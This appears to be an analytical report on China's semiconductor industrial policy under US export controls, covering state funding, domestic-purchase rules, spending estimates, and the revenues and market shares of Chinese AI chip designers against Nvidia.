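*How much do the next few years matter?* By late 2026 this question had become urgent because of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group reports that Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect the approach to full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, to take only months. Huang and others regard self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development. If the leader at that point gains a decisive advantage, delaying China by two or three years could justify accepting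 a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If the effects arrive gradually, the same delay is much less useful, and China will still have the industry it built in response after the delay ends.

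## What Beijing pays for and requires

Defenders of the export controls say Beijing would have sought self-reliance whatever Washington did. Beijing's policy aims and early spending support this view. The rules that push Chinese companies to buy Chinese products support it much less, because the strictest of them came after October 2022.

### A drive older than the controls

The Communist Party has favored self-reliance for decades, according to Ruwitch (2023) in *U.S. restrictions on tech investment in China bolster China's policy of self-reliance*. The current phase of chip policy began in 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline for the industry. The guideline set targets and offered tax relief, direct financing, and equity from central and regional investment funds, according to Tiffert (2023) in *Silicon Triangle*. The most important of these funds was the China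 Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund.

A year later, the Made in China 2025 plan added the 70% self-sufficiency target, with an interim target of 40% by 2020. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021) calls the 70% target aspirational. In February 2017, Fortune reported on a Chinese plan to invest $150 billion in chips between 2015 and 2025.

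Beijing's aim changed over these years, though. Kennedy (2026), a CSIS specialist on Chinese industrial policy, notes that Made in China 2025 was originally meant to raise China's position in international supply chains, not to replace them. Self-reliance became an explicit goal only in the five-year plan for 2021–25. By then BIS had put Huawei on its Entity List and cut the company off from foreign foundries. Both the self-reliance goal and the Big Fund's second phase, which started in October 2019, therefore came after the first American restrictions but before the controls of October 2022.

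Kennedy concludes that China had already taken many steps towards self-reliance, and that Western restrictions clearly accelerated them and gave Beijing a blueprint for where to concentrate. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, similarly told a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* that two waves of American action, under the first Trump administration and then in 2022 and 2023, pushed an existing programme "into high gear".

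*China Trends #24*, a survey of Chinese-language writing on chips (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), describes criticism of the blueprint by Li Xianjun, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Li thinks current policy focuses too much on the chokepoints that American restrictions created, and would prefer a broader push for competitiveness, with priority for AI chips. If Li is right, the controls have redirected Chinese effort as well as increased it, because engineers who spend years reproducing a Dutch company's machine can't spend that time inventing something new.

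The table sets out the main measures in order, with the kind of evidence behind each.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | State Council guideline; first phase of the Big Fund, 139 billion yuan | Published policy |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025: 40% self-sufficiency by 2020, 70% by 2025 | Published policy |
| October 2019 | Second phase of the Big Fund, about 204 billion yuan | Public record |
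| December 2022 | Support package of more than 1 trillion yuan over five years | Press report, unnamed sources |
| May 2024 | Third phase of the Big Fund, 344 billion yuan | Company register |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping's pledge of policy support for AI | State media |
| November 2025 | Order that state-funded data centres use Chinese AI chips | Press report, unnamed sources |
| December 2025 | Support package of 200–500 billion yuan under discussion | Press report, unnamed sources |
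| Late 2025 | Requirement that new chip factories buy at least half their equipment in China | Press report, unnamed sources |
| 2026 | Five-year plan for 2026–30 | Published policy |
| August 2026 | Revised regulation on chip layout designs | Published law |
| September 2026 | Five-year plan for electronics manufacturing | Published policy |

According to NPR, Xi said China needed scientific breakthroughs to gain superiority in AI and promised significant policy support. The national five-year plan for 2026–30 goes further. Chan reads it as calling for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors.

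The electronics plan followed on 15 September 2026. People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) reports that the plan puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its priorities for strengthening basic industry. "Full-chain" means that design, manufacturing, packaging, equipment, materials and software should advance together, since losing any one can stop production. The plan also supports AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips.

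The plan's headline targets cover the whole electronics industry, which should have revenue above 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) by 2030 and spend 3.5% of revenue on research and development. Li Xianjun gives more specific figures for chips, including annual sales above 2.4 trillion yuan by 2030, but Duchâtel and colleagues are unsure whether these are Li's own forecasts or goals from a draft of the plan. China's chip sales rose 20% in 2025 to 1.73 trillion yuan, so they would need to grow only about 7% a year to reach that level.

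Two other measures from August 2026 are more modest. The State Council revised its 2001 regulation on layout designs, the physical arrangement of a chip's circuits. From 15 October, applicants must declare that their work is original, and serious infringers face punitive damages, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised regulation on protection of IC layout-designs* (2026). This should help Chinese design firms that worry about domestic rivals copying their work. The city of Beijing also announced a plan to use AI throughout chip production, from design to materials (Li, 2026, *Beijing's AI4Chip plan puts AI to work on EDA, fabs, advanced packaging*).

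### How the money reaches companies

The Big Fund mostly buys shares. When it buys new shares from a chipmaker, the company gets cash that it never has to repay. The fund can sell its stake and invest again if the company does well, but the state loses its money if the company fails. An equity investment is therefore a subsidy only to the extent that the fund pays more, or accepts more risk, than a private investor would.

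Ebrahimi's *China's SME Industrial Policy*, a study of state funding for makers of semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), describes the fund's investments in its first two phases. Between 2014 and 2018 the first phase invested in 23 companies. Chip manufacturing received 67% of the money, design 17%, packaging and testing 10%, and equipment and materials only 6%. By March 2022 the second phase had announced investments of 79 billion yuan, less than 40% of its capital, with 10% for equipment and materials.

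The Big Fund gave toolmakers very little of its money in the early years, so their weak record before the controls partly reflects Beijing's preference for factories. This weakens the evidence that supporters of the acceleration view draw from the toolmakers.

The Big Fund's third phase is the largest. TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) lists 19 shareholders from the company register. The Ministry of Finance holds 17.4%, or about 60 billion yuan, so most of the capital comes from outside its budget. The investment arm of China Development Bank, a state bank, holds 10.5%. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) attributes the closer state oversight of this phase to US-led sanctions and to fraud and corruption under the earlier model.

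The new investments now have a 15-year term, according to All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry*. In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's largest foundry, after a record buyout on Shanghai's Star Market (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

Other investors are now setting up similar funds on a smaller scale. Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*, connects them with Beijing's call for "patient" capital, meaning money whose owners can wait many years for a return:

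- In June 2026 a group led by the memory maker CXMT set up a fund of 3.91 billion yuan for long-term research. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* lists a fund tied to Shanghai's local government as a 20% investor, and an Alibaba affiliate with about 10%.
- In July the state insurer China Life committed 4.999 billion yuan to a chip fund of 5 billion yuan, according to Li (2026), in *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*.
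- In October three listed chip companies joined state investors from Shanghai and the nearby city of Kunshan in a fund of 2.5 billion yuan, as reported in Eastmoney's *三家科创板上市半导体公司+沪昆两地国资 组建25亿元私募股权投资基金* (2026).

Together these three funds have about 11.4 billion yuan, equal to about 3% of the Big Fund's third phase. Chip companies have put their own money into them alongside the state's.

Provincial and city governments provide more of the money than the Big Fund does, according to research that Duchâtel and colleagues cite. They take stakes in local companies through investment funds. They also supply land, help companies recruit, and introduce them to customers. Ho (2025) explains in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* that local officials are keen to do this because their careers depend on local economic performance. They therefore each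 want a complete local supply chain, including the parts that another city already does better.

Beijing's plans are a poor guide to where the money goes. Ebrahimi tested whether state-owned enterprises followed the Big Fund into the toolmakers it backed between 2021 and 2023, and found no consistent pattern. At AMEC, a leading maker of etching machines, state-owned shareholders all moved in the same direction after only 4 of 11 changes in the central government's stake. Duchâtel and colleagues, however, say the Big Fund's creation encouraged local governments to invest alongside it. Both can be right, since Ebrahimi's data cover a much later period and do not separate out local governments.

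Officials can direct grants easily because they award them case by case. Tax credits go to any company that meets the conditions, but they are worth little to a company without taxable profits. Ebrahimi estimates that grants and tax credits to toolmakers equaled 27% to 31% of the state's equity investment in them from 2021 to 2023. Grants recovered in 2023, while tax credits kept falling.

Kennedy also lists cheap electricity among the government's tools. It is particularly useful for AI data centres with Chinese chips because Huawei's large systems, according to Chan, use more power than comparable American ones. For example, if a Chinese system needed twice as much electricity for the same work, halving its electricity price would make the two bills equal. The state or the power company would then bear the cost of the chip's lower efficiency, which most totals of chip subsidies would not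 include.

### Rules that create customers

Money helps a company make a product, but somebody still has to buy it. In recent years Beijing has increasingly made the purchase compulsory.

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would judge more advanced projects case by case. FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) calls this "new legislation", which goes further than the evidence. Duchâtel and colleagues treat the order as fact in their introduction, but a later chapter says China "supposedly" issued guidance. Such an order can be real without being published, but outsiders cannot check its exact wording or how many exceptions officials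 allow.

The order extends an existing practice. Duchâtel and colleagues report that Shanghai first tried a rule requiring 50% domestic sourcing, and the authorities then applied it nationwide to state-funded infrastructure. Such rules guarantee a market for Huawei and smaller designers such as Cambricon and Biren.

Requirements to buy domestic chips have a limited effect on production in the short run because SMIC's capacity is already scarce, so a state data centre's order may just take chips from a private company. The longer-term effect could be larger, because a chip designer with guaranteed customers can justify spending on software and its next chip.

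The requirement for chip factories is also unpublished. The Decoder's *China's semiconductor independence push*, citing another Reuters report, says companies that want a permit to build or expand a factory must show that Chinese suppliers will provide at least half of the equipment. Officials usually reject applications that don't meet this threshold, but they make exceptions when Chinese tools are in short supply and for advanced production lines that need machines no Chinese company makes yet. One source told Reuters that the authorities eventually want factories to use only domestic equipment.

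Officials were already asking at the end of 2025 for half of the tools in new factories to be Chinese-made, though Triolo does not expect every new factory to manage this until 2028. If he is roughly right, officials must be either granting many exceptions or making some factories accept tools that are not ready, which at least gives the toolmakers experience.

In December 2022, The Business Standard's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* carried a Reuters report, based on three sources, of a planned package of more than 1 trillion yuan. Most of the aid would subsidize purchases of domestic equipment, covering 20% of the cost, according to OODA Loop's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* (2022). A subsidy puts less pressure on chipmakers than a permit condition does, because a factory manager can turn down a 20% discount on a machine that might ruin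 wafers, but would find it much harder to refuse a condition for getting a permit.

### How much Beijing has spent

NPR's report from the Shenzhen expo put Chinese government spending on the chip industry at "upward of $200 billion", without giving a source or time period. Published estimates range from under $2 billion to more than $300 billion, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers |
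|---|---|---|
| $1.75 billion | 2022 | Subsidies to about 190 listed chip companies |
| About $97 billion | Since 2014 | Capital of the Big Fund's three phases |
| $142 billion | 2014–2023 | Direct support for the whole industry |
| Upward of $200 billion | Not stated | Not stated |
| About $322 billion | To 2023 | Includes announced funds, foreign acquisitions and purchases of foreign equipment |

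The smallest figure appears in Tom's Hardware's *China poured nearly $2 billion into its own semiconductor industry last year*. It leaves out unlisted companies and all equity investment. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, from a German research institute on China, says China has invested more than 686 billion yuan through the Big Fund since 2014. The three phases add up as follows:

139 + 204 + 344 = 687 billion yuan

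So the MERICS figure is really the fund's capital, part of which it may not invest for years.

The $142 billion estimate is from a chart by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which Kennedy used. Tom's Hardware's *China has spent 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* points out that it stops before the Big Fund's third phase. Adding that phase gives

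$142 billion + $47.5 billion = $189.5 billion

A modest allowance for other support since 2023 would bring this above $200 billion. This reconstruction is the most plausible basis for NPR's number. If it is right, the number is an estimate of total support since 2014 and combines money already provided with money a fund has only raised. NPR's sentence places the spending "in the shadow of U.S. export controls", which could lead readers to think that Beijing committed $200 billion in response to them. By this reconstruction, well over half of the money came before the controls or would have come from funds that already existed in 2022.

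The highest estimate comes from Opportimes' *Semiconductor industry* (2023), which relays a US congressional analysis. The estimate counts as spending the roughly $150 billion that an early announcement said the Big Fund would channel into the industry, which is probably the main reason it is so high. The fund's first phase raised about $20 billion. China also spent money on equipment from foreign toolmakers.

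ITIF's *China's Semiconductor Strategy Produces Uneven Results, New Report Finds* (2024) refers to "hundreds of billions of dollars" in subsidies and says China invests as much every year as the United States does through its CHIPS and Science Act. If American support is $39 billion, the figure used in the comparison with China's $142 billion, China would be investing nearly three times its average of $14 billion a year. Ebrahimi doubts that anyone can give a precise total, because China does not publish its public spending in enough detail and many chip companies are private.

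Any total should exclude two large packages reported in the press. One is the trillion-yuan plan of 2022. For the other, Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025) carried a Bloomberg report in December 2025 that officials were discussing 200 to 500 billion yuan of support, with the amounts and recipients still unsettled. If the government did adopt either plan, some of the money may have gone out through programmes that other estimates already count.

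Chan mentions a new $138 billion national venture capital fund for technology, but only part of it can be for chips because robotics is one of its main targets.

### What the money bought

Semiconductors are the only one of the ten priority areas of Made in China 2025 where the government missed its targets, according to Duchâtel and colleagues. The American restrictions can't be the whole explanation, though some analysts take the shortfall as proof that they worked. China also missed its interim target of 40% self-sufficiency by 2020, as Patrick Body noted for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business. That deadline passed almost two years before the October 2022 controls.

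Kennedy calls the drive for the most advanced chips a "disruptive failure". By the figures he uses, companies headquartered in China account for 4.5% of global chip sales, against more than 50% for American ones. American chip companies also spend 17.7% of their sales on research and development, compared with 9.2% for Chinese companies. He blames weak results across many industries on several habits of Chinese policy. Officials name so many priorities that it is unclear which come first. They favour state-owned and local firms for reasons other than merit. Once a product becomes a priority, too many companies start making it, and the weak ones take a long time to leave the market.

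Ho describes the same waste but is more positive about its results. Subsidised companies in different cities expand at the same time, so prices fall and many companies lose money. But their customers get cheaper chips, and the producers' costs fall as they gain experience. Ho credits local governments with several strong companies, including the memory makers CXMT in Hefei and YMTC in Wuhan, and SiCarrier in Shenzhen. China has also become a large producer of chips at 28 nanometres and above, where its low prices threaten foreign competitors.

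Duchâtel reports that many Chinese analysts see overcapacity as "intentional inefficiency" that eventually leaves only strong firms standing. Ho disagrees that Beijing planned the surplus, and has the better evidence, since Beijing appears to be trying to reduce it. Central officials have repeatedly warned against overcapacity and encouraged mergers. Duchâtel and colleagues also describe a plan to combine hundreds of equipment and materials suppliers into about a dozen, and say the Big Fund's third phase has sharply reduced the role of local governments.

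The OECD and Beijing also disagree over how much subsidies explain Chinese firms' gains. OECD (2026) puts subsidies to 15 industries worldwide at $108 billion in 2024 and ranks semiconductors among the five most heavily subsidised relative to sales. It found that Chinese firms received on average three to eight times as much support as firms in OECD member countries between 2005 and 2024. The South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report* attributes nearly 60% of Chinese firms' recent gains in overseas market share to state support. Beijing dismissed the OECD's findings as one-sided.

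In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo study more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and argue that profits, internal cash flow and equity now drive growth in the newer industries more than cheap credit does. This may well be true of Chinese industry in general, but the argument is weaker for chips, because some of the equity comes from the Big Fund and local governments.

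### Before and after October 2022

If the controls changed Chinese policy, one would expect a difference in spending, in rules or in results.

| | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund capital | 343 billion yuan, in two phases | 344 billion yuan, in one phase |
| Investment in toolmakers, state and private | $6.27 billion in 2021 | $2.86 billion in 2023 |
| Rules on buying Chinese products | National targets | Conditions for building factories and state-funded data centres |
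| Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market | 10% or less | 41% in 2025 |

The third phase of the Big Fund, at 344 billion yuan, is as large as the first two combined, but its size alone doesn't show that annual spending has risen. The first two phases had to last from 2014 to 2024, at about 34 billion yuan a year. Spread evenly over its 15-year term, the third comes to about 23 billion a year, though the real pace is probably faster because investment funds usually spend most of their money early.

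State equity investment in toolmakers fell from $3.26 billion in 2021 to $0.89 billion in 2022, then rose to $1.78 billion in 2023, by Ebrahimi's estimates. Ebrahimi thinks the 2022 dip mainly reflects the cost of COVID-19 lockdowns, which left local governments short of cash. The figures exclude SiCarrier, which publishes no accounts, and stop before the Big Fund's third phase.

Beijing's money may not explain the toolmakers' later success. Their share of the Chinese market was rising by 2024, after two years in which they had received much less investment than in 2021. This fits Triolo's argument that they had lacked customers more than capital, and a former employee of the toolmaker Naura told Reuters much the same. But toolmakers take time to turn investment into sales, so some of their sales in 2024 and 2025 may have resulted from the 2021 money.

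Beijing's rules changed more clearly than its spending. Before the controls, it set national targets and hoped that companies would meet them. Afterwards, it made buying domestic products a condition of getting a permit or using state money. Kennedy thinks American restrictions helped bring Chinese companies into line with the government, though many had been "grudging partners" in self-reliance. The requirement that half of a chip factory's tools be Chinese suggests that companies and the government are still not fully aligned, since officials would have little reason to impose it if managers would have chosen those tools anyway.

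Results are the hardest part to interpret because demand for AI took off just as the controls began. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after BIS announced them. Chinese chip sales rose from 1.23 trillion yuan in 2023 to 1.73 trillion in 2025, and People's Daily Online reports that chip exports passed $200 billion for the first time in 2025. Sales could have grown strongly without the controls or new Chinese policy, since chip companies in other countries were also benefiting from AI.

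Market shares are more useful than sales figures, because a general boom lifts the sales of Chinese and foreign suppliers alike. Chan cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that the Chinese share of AI chips rose to 41%, which shows that buyers replaced foreign products with Chinese ones. The increase can't be divided between the effects of American and Chinese rules, because from 2025 both governments were, for opposite reasons, keeping Nvidia's chips out of Chinese data centres.

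Chinese toolmakers' share of the home market for chipmaking tools rose by ten percentage points in 2025. The 50% requirement can explain very little of that increase, because officials had been enforcing it for only a few months by the end of the year, and factories order their tools after they get their permits. It will explain more from 2026 onwards. The requirement exempts many of the advanced lines that the US controls target, so it applies most strictly to factories for ordinary chips, where managers can often still buy foreign machines. Any further gains there will be due more to Beijing's requirement than to the US controls.

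## The AI chip designers besides Huawei

Huawei is one of several companies selling the Chinese AI chips that Beijing has ordered state-funded data centres to use. In 2025 Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million accelerator cards in China, and Huawei accounted for about half, or 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters story on figures from the research firm IDC. IDC tracks ten other Chinese suppliers. If the controls created customers for companies that used to lack them, as the acceleration view holds, the effect should be easiest to see among these smaller firms.

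None of the companies below owns a foundry, so a new designer gives Chinese buyers more choice without necessarily giving them more chips.

The designers have taken two approaches, GPUs and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which Cao (2026) compares in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip*. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video-game graphics, but programmers can use them for new kinds of calculation by changing their code. An ASIC, or custom chip, devotes more of its area to a narrow range of work, such as multiplying the large grids of numbers inside an AI model. It can do that work with fewer transistors and less electricity, but may run badly if the design of AI models changes.

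### Chip arms of the internet companies

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is the second-largest Chinese supplier and sells custom chips. It shipped about 265,000 cards in 2025 and 133,000 in the first half of 2026; the second figure is from Southern Metropolis Daily's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026). Alibaba's cloud business is the obvious customer, but T-Head also has outside buyers. In September 2025, Chinese state television showed its accelerators in a Qinghai data centre belonging to China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. T-Head is still part of Alibaba and doesn't publish its own quarterly accounts, so shipments are the best public measure of its performance.

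Kunlunxin, the chip arm of the search company Baidu, also sells custom chips. Samsung manufactured the first of them under a deal the two companies announced in 2019. Baidu is Kunlunxin's largest customer, according to trend.at's *Baidus KI-Sparte plant Börsengang mit 50 Mrd. Dollar* (2026). Tencent also buys its chips, and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, was considering them in June 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9. An order from Tencent is better evidence of quality than one from Baidu, because Tencent competes with Baidu in AI and has no reason to support Baidu's chip business.

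Baidu said in January 2026 that Kunlunxin, its AI chip unit, had filed confidentially to list separately in Hong Kong. In June the news site The Information reported a target valuation of $50 billion. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) relays an unusual request by Kunlunxin, which reportedly asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times the amount they planned to invest in shares.

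This could be a sign of weak demand, since a company with more orders than it can fill doesn't need to tie chip purchases to its shares. It could also be opportunism. Companies raised nearly $44 billion from share sales in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO*), and in a market that eager, potential customers value a place in a popular listing. Either way, any sales Kunlunxin made on these terms would be weak evidence that buyers like the chips. The story comes from two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it.

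Custom chips suit an internet company because it knows which models it will run and roughly how many requests its users will make. Its own engineers can write the chip's software once, whereas an outside supplier has to persuade thousands of developers to leave Nvidia's tools. Custom designs can also save transistors, which matters more in China than elsewhere because Chinese foundries have more trouble shrinking them.

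AI model developers are now designing their own chips too. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, links this to rising demand for inference, tighter access to Nvidia's GPUs, and the limited capacity and software of Huawei's alternatives. Designing a chip in-house can avoid the software problem and reduces a company's dependence on Huawei, but the chip still has to compete for capacity at the same few Chinese foundries. The US rule of November 2026 makes it harder for a Chinese designer to use a foreign one.

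### Cambricon and Hygon

Cambricon, a Beijing company that sells custom accelerators under the Siyuan name, has been listed on the Shanghai stock exchange since 2020. China's largest internet companies are rapidly installing processors from Huawei and Cambricon (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). TSMC used to manufacture Cambricon's most advanced chips, but BIS put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, which in practice ended its access to TSMC. Companies like Cambricon now have to compete for SMIC's advanced capacity, which, according to Triolo, SMIC rations between Huawei and other designers.

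Cambricon is nonetheless very profitable. Its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), an unaudited filing for July to September, reports revenue of 3.53 billion yuan, up 104% on a year earlier, and net profit of 1.40 billion yuan, up 148%. Over the first nine months, government grants that Cambricon classed as non-recurring came to 123 million yuan, about 3% of its net profit of 3.71 billion, so it no longer depends on such grants to make a profit. Rules that steer buyers towards Chinese chips may well help it much more, but the accounts record that help as ordinary sales.

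During 2026 Cambricon's sales growth picked up but its profit growth slowed. Revenue rose 13.5% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 7.8% the quarter before, according to Zheng (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Net profit rose 8.2%, compared with 28.1%. China Securities Journal's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) reports that Cambricon's inventories grew from 8.2 billion yuan at the end of June to 11.7 billion at the end of September, more than three times its revenue for the quarter. Companies value inventory at roughly what it cost them, and Cambricon's costs are well below its prices, so the stock would last considerably longer than three quarters at the current rate of sales.

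China Securities Journal interprets Cambricon's stockpile as a large effort to secure supplies. The 3.0 billion yuan Cambricon had paid suppliers in advance supports that interpretation, as does the rise in the short-term notes it owed them, from 0.35 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 5.0 billion. Buying whatever is available makes sense if foundry capacity and memory are scarce. But customers' advance payments to Cambricon fell over the same quarter, from 188 million yuan to 141 million, so customers are not financing the stockpile, and Cambricon bears the risk that a better chip appears before it has sold its current one.

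It plans to sell a great deal more. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports a target of at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026, 2027 and 2028 combined. If the fourth quarter of 2026 matches the third, revenue for the year will be about 13 billion yuan. That leaves

(100 − 13) ÷ 2 = 43.5 billion yuan

for each of the next two years, more than three times the 2026 figure. Cambricon would need many more wafers to get there, or much higher prices. Investors seem less sure of it than they were. The share price fell 37% from its high at the end of June to 23 October, by Zheng's reckoning. Cambricon was still worth 586 billion yuan, or about $88 billion, against Kunlunxin's target of $50 billion. IDC has the two companies shipping the same number of cards in 2025, about 116,000 each.

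Hygon has more revenue than Cambricon but sells fewer accelerators. It designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary servers, and AI accelerators that it calls deep computing units (Cao, 2026, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*). It listed on Shanghai's Star Market in 2022. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue rose 58% to 15.0 billion yuan and its net profit rose 45% to 2.8 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose 16% from the second, but net profit fell by nearly 6%.

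Hygon's revenue is a poor measure of its position in the AI market because it combines the two product lines. The server maker Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, is one natural buyer for its accelerators. In July 2026 Sugon opened a computing cluster that it says can support more than 100,000 Chinese accelerator cards. Hygon shipped about 60,000 accelerators in the first half of the year, by IDC's count, which would not be enough to fill the cluster.

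### The younger GPU firms

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame were all founded between 2018 and 2020, but they chose different strategies. Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren were losing money when they went public.

Moore Threads is a Beijing company, founded in 2020, whose shares have traded on the Star Market since December 2025. Its GPUs handle graphics as well as AI. Its main data-centre GPU is the MTT S5000, and it also sells complete computing clusters under the name Kua'e, so customers don't have to connect the chips themselves. In July 2026 the company told investors that the S5000 was in mass production and claimed that it matched top international chips for computing efficiency. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Moore Threads had record third-quarter revenue of 1.55 billion yuan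 but does not mention whether it made a profit.

Shanghai-based MetaX joined the Star Market in the same month. It offers GPU computing platforms to Chinese customers and has been working to make its products compatible with local suppliers' parts. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.5 billion yuan. MetaX forecast a net profit of 587 million to 717 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026, after losing 346 million in the same period of 2025. Zheng calculated that the forecast implied a third-quarter result between a loss of 25 million yuan and a profit of 105 million. That means MetaX made about 612 million yuan in the first half, on revenue of 1.32 billion. Chip sales alone cannot easily explain a 46% net margin followed by a quarter near break-even. A one-off gain may have lifted first-half profit, in which case the nine-month figure overstates how well the business is doing.

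Biren listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. It announced its first GPU, manufactured by TSMC, in 2022. BIS put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List in October 2023, and both have had to find other ways to get chips made. Biren reported in its listing documents that it had revenue of about 337 million yuan in 2024 and a loss of about 1.5 billion yuan. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, Biren's managers told a Goldman Sachs conference in May 2026 that Chinese cloud companies were keen to test new domestic GPUs because they lacked the computing power to meet demand.

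Enflame has the closest ties to a single buyer, Tencent, which is both its largest shareholder and its largest customer. In August 2026 Enflame was planning to raise $893 million on the Star Market. *China GPU race, Part 2* (Li, 2026) treats the plan as a sign of financial strain as well as opportunity. A Tencent executive said in June that the company would bring in more Chinese chips in the second half of the year, for its own use and for its cloud customers. Enflame should get some of those orders, although Kunlunxin will be competing for them.

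Biren's remark to the conference partly supports the acceleration view, since cloud companies are trying unfamiliar chips. But they are doing so because of a general shortage of computing power, to which both the controls and the AI boom contributed. A company that tests a Biren GPU because it can't get enough chips of any kind might stop buying from Biren once the shortage ends.

### Large percentages and small bases

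Zhang reports that Moore Threads' third-quarter revenue rose 1,773.92% in a year. A percentage like that mostly reflects the starting point, which one can recover by dividing the new figure by one plus the growth rate:

1.55 billion ÷ 18.74 = 83 million yuan

That was about $12 million for a quarter. The table does the same for the other companies with third-quarter figures. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

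| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Growth | Added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | 0.08 | 1.55 | 1,774% | 1.47 |
| MetaX | 0.32 | 1.50 | 367% | 1.18 |
| Cambricon | 1.73 | 3.53 | 104% | 1.80 |
| Hygon | 4.03 | 5.86 | 45% | 1.83 |

Hygon grew the slowest but added the most revenue, though some of that came from CPUs. Together, the four companies roughly doubled their revenue, from 6.2 billion yuan to 12.4 billion. This combined growth describes the industry more fairly than any growth rate in the thousands of percent.

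Moore Threads' starting quarter was also unusually low for the company. It forecast revenue of 1.65 billion to 1.75 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 135% to 149% from a year earlier, which implies about 700 million yuan for the first half of 2025, or 350 million a quarter. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only 83 million. The latest quarterly figure is about 340% above the average quarter in the first half of 2025. This suggests that sales come in large, irregular orders, as one would expect of a company that sells whole clusters, and that a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

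Profits differ more between these companies than sales do. In the third quarter Cambricon kept 40% of its revenue as net profit and Hygon kept 18%. A 40% margin is consistent with a supplier whose customers have few alternatives. Higher prices could therefore account for part of the growth in revenue, so that growth doesn't measure how many more chips these companies delivered.

### Who replaced Nvidia

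Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huang had been campaigning against the controls, so he had reason to stress the loss. IDC's figures are more useful because they count every supplier in the same way.

IDC counted about 2.0 million accelerators shipped in China from January to June 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the main shares, shown here beside the full-year 2025 figures. Unit counts are approximate where IDC published only a percentage.

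| Supplier | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 60,000 | 3% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 units, 44% fewer than in the first half of 2025. That implies it shipped about 1.21 million in the earlier period, so the drop was about 530,000. Huawei shipped slightly more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so its shipments grew by at most 272,000, about half of Nvidia's drop.

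To see who supplied the rest, one needs the size of the whole market a year earlier. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) provides the means. It reports that GPU shipments from all suppliers fell 26% to 991,000, while shipments of other accelerators rose by almost 80% to 1,016,000. The market in the first half of 2025 was therefore about

991,000 ÷ 0.74 + 1,016,000 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1,900,000

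This fits IDC's total of about 4 million for the whole of 2025. The change over the year then breaks down as follows.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,210,000 | 678,000 | −530,000 |
| Huawei | just over 300,000 | 572,000 | up to +270,000 |
| All others | about 390,000 | 757,000 | about +365,000 |
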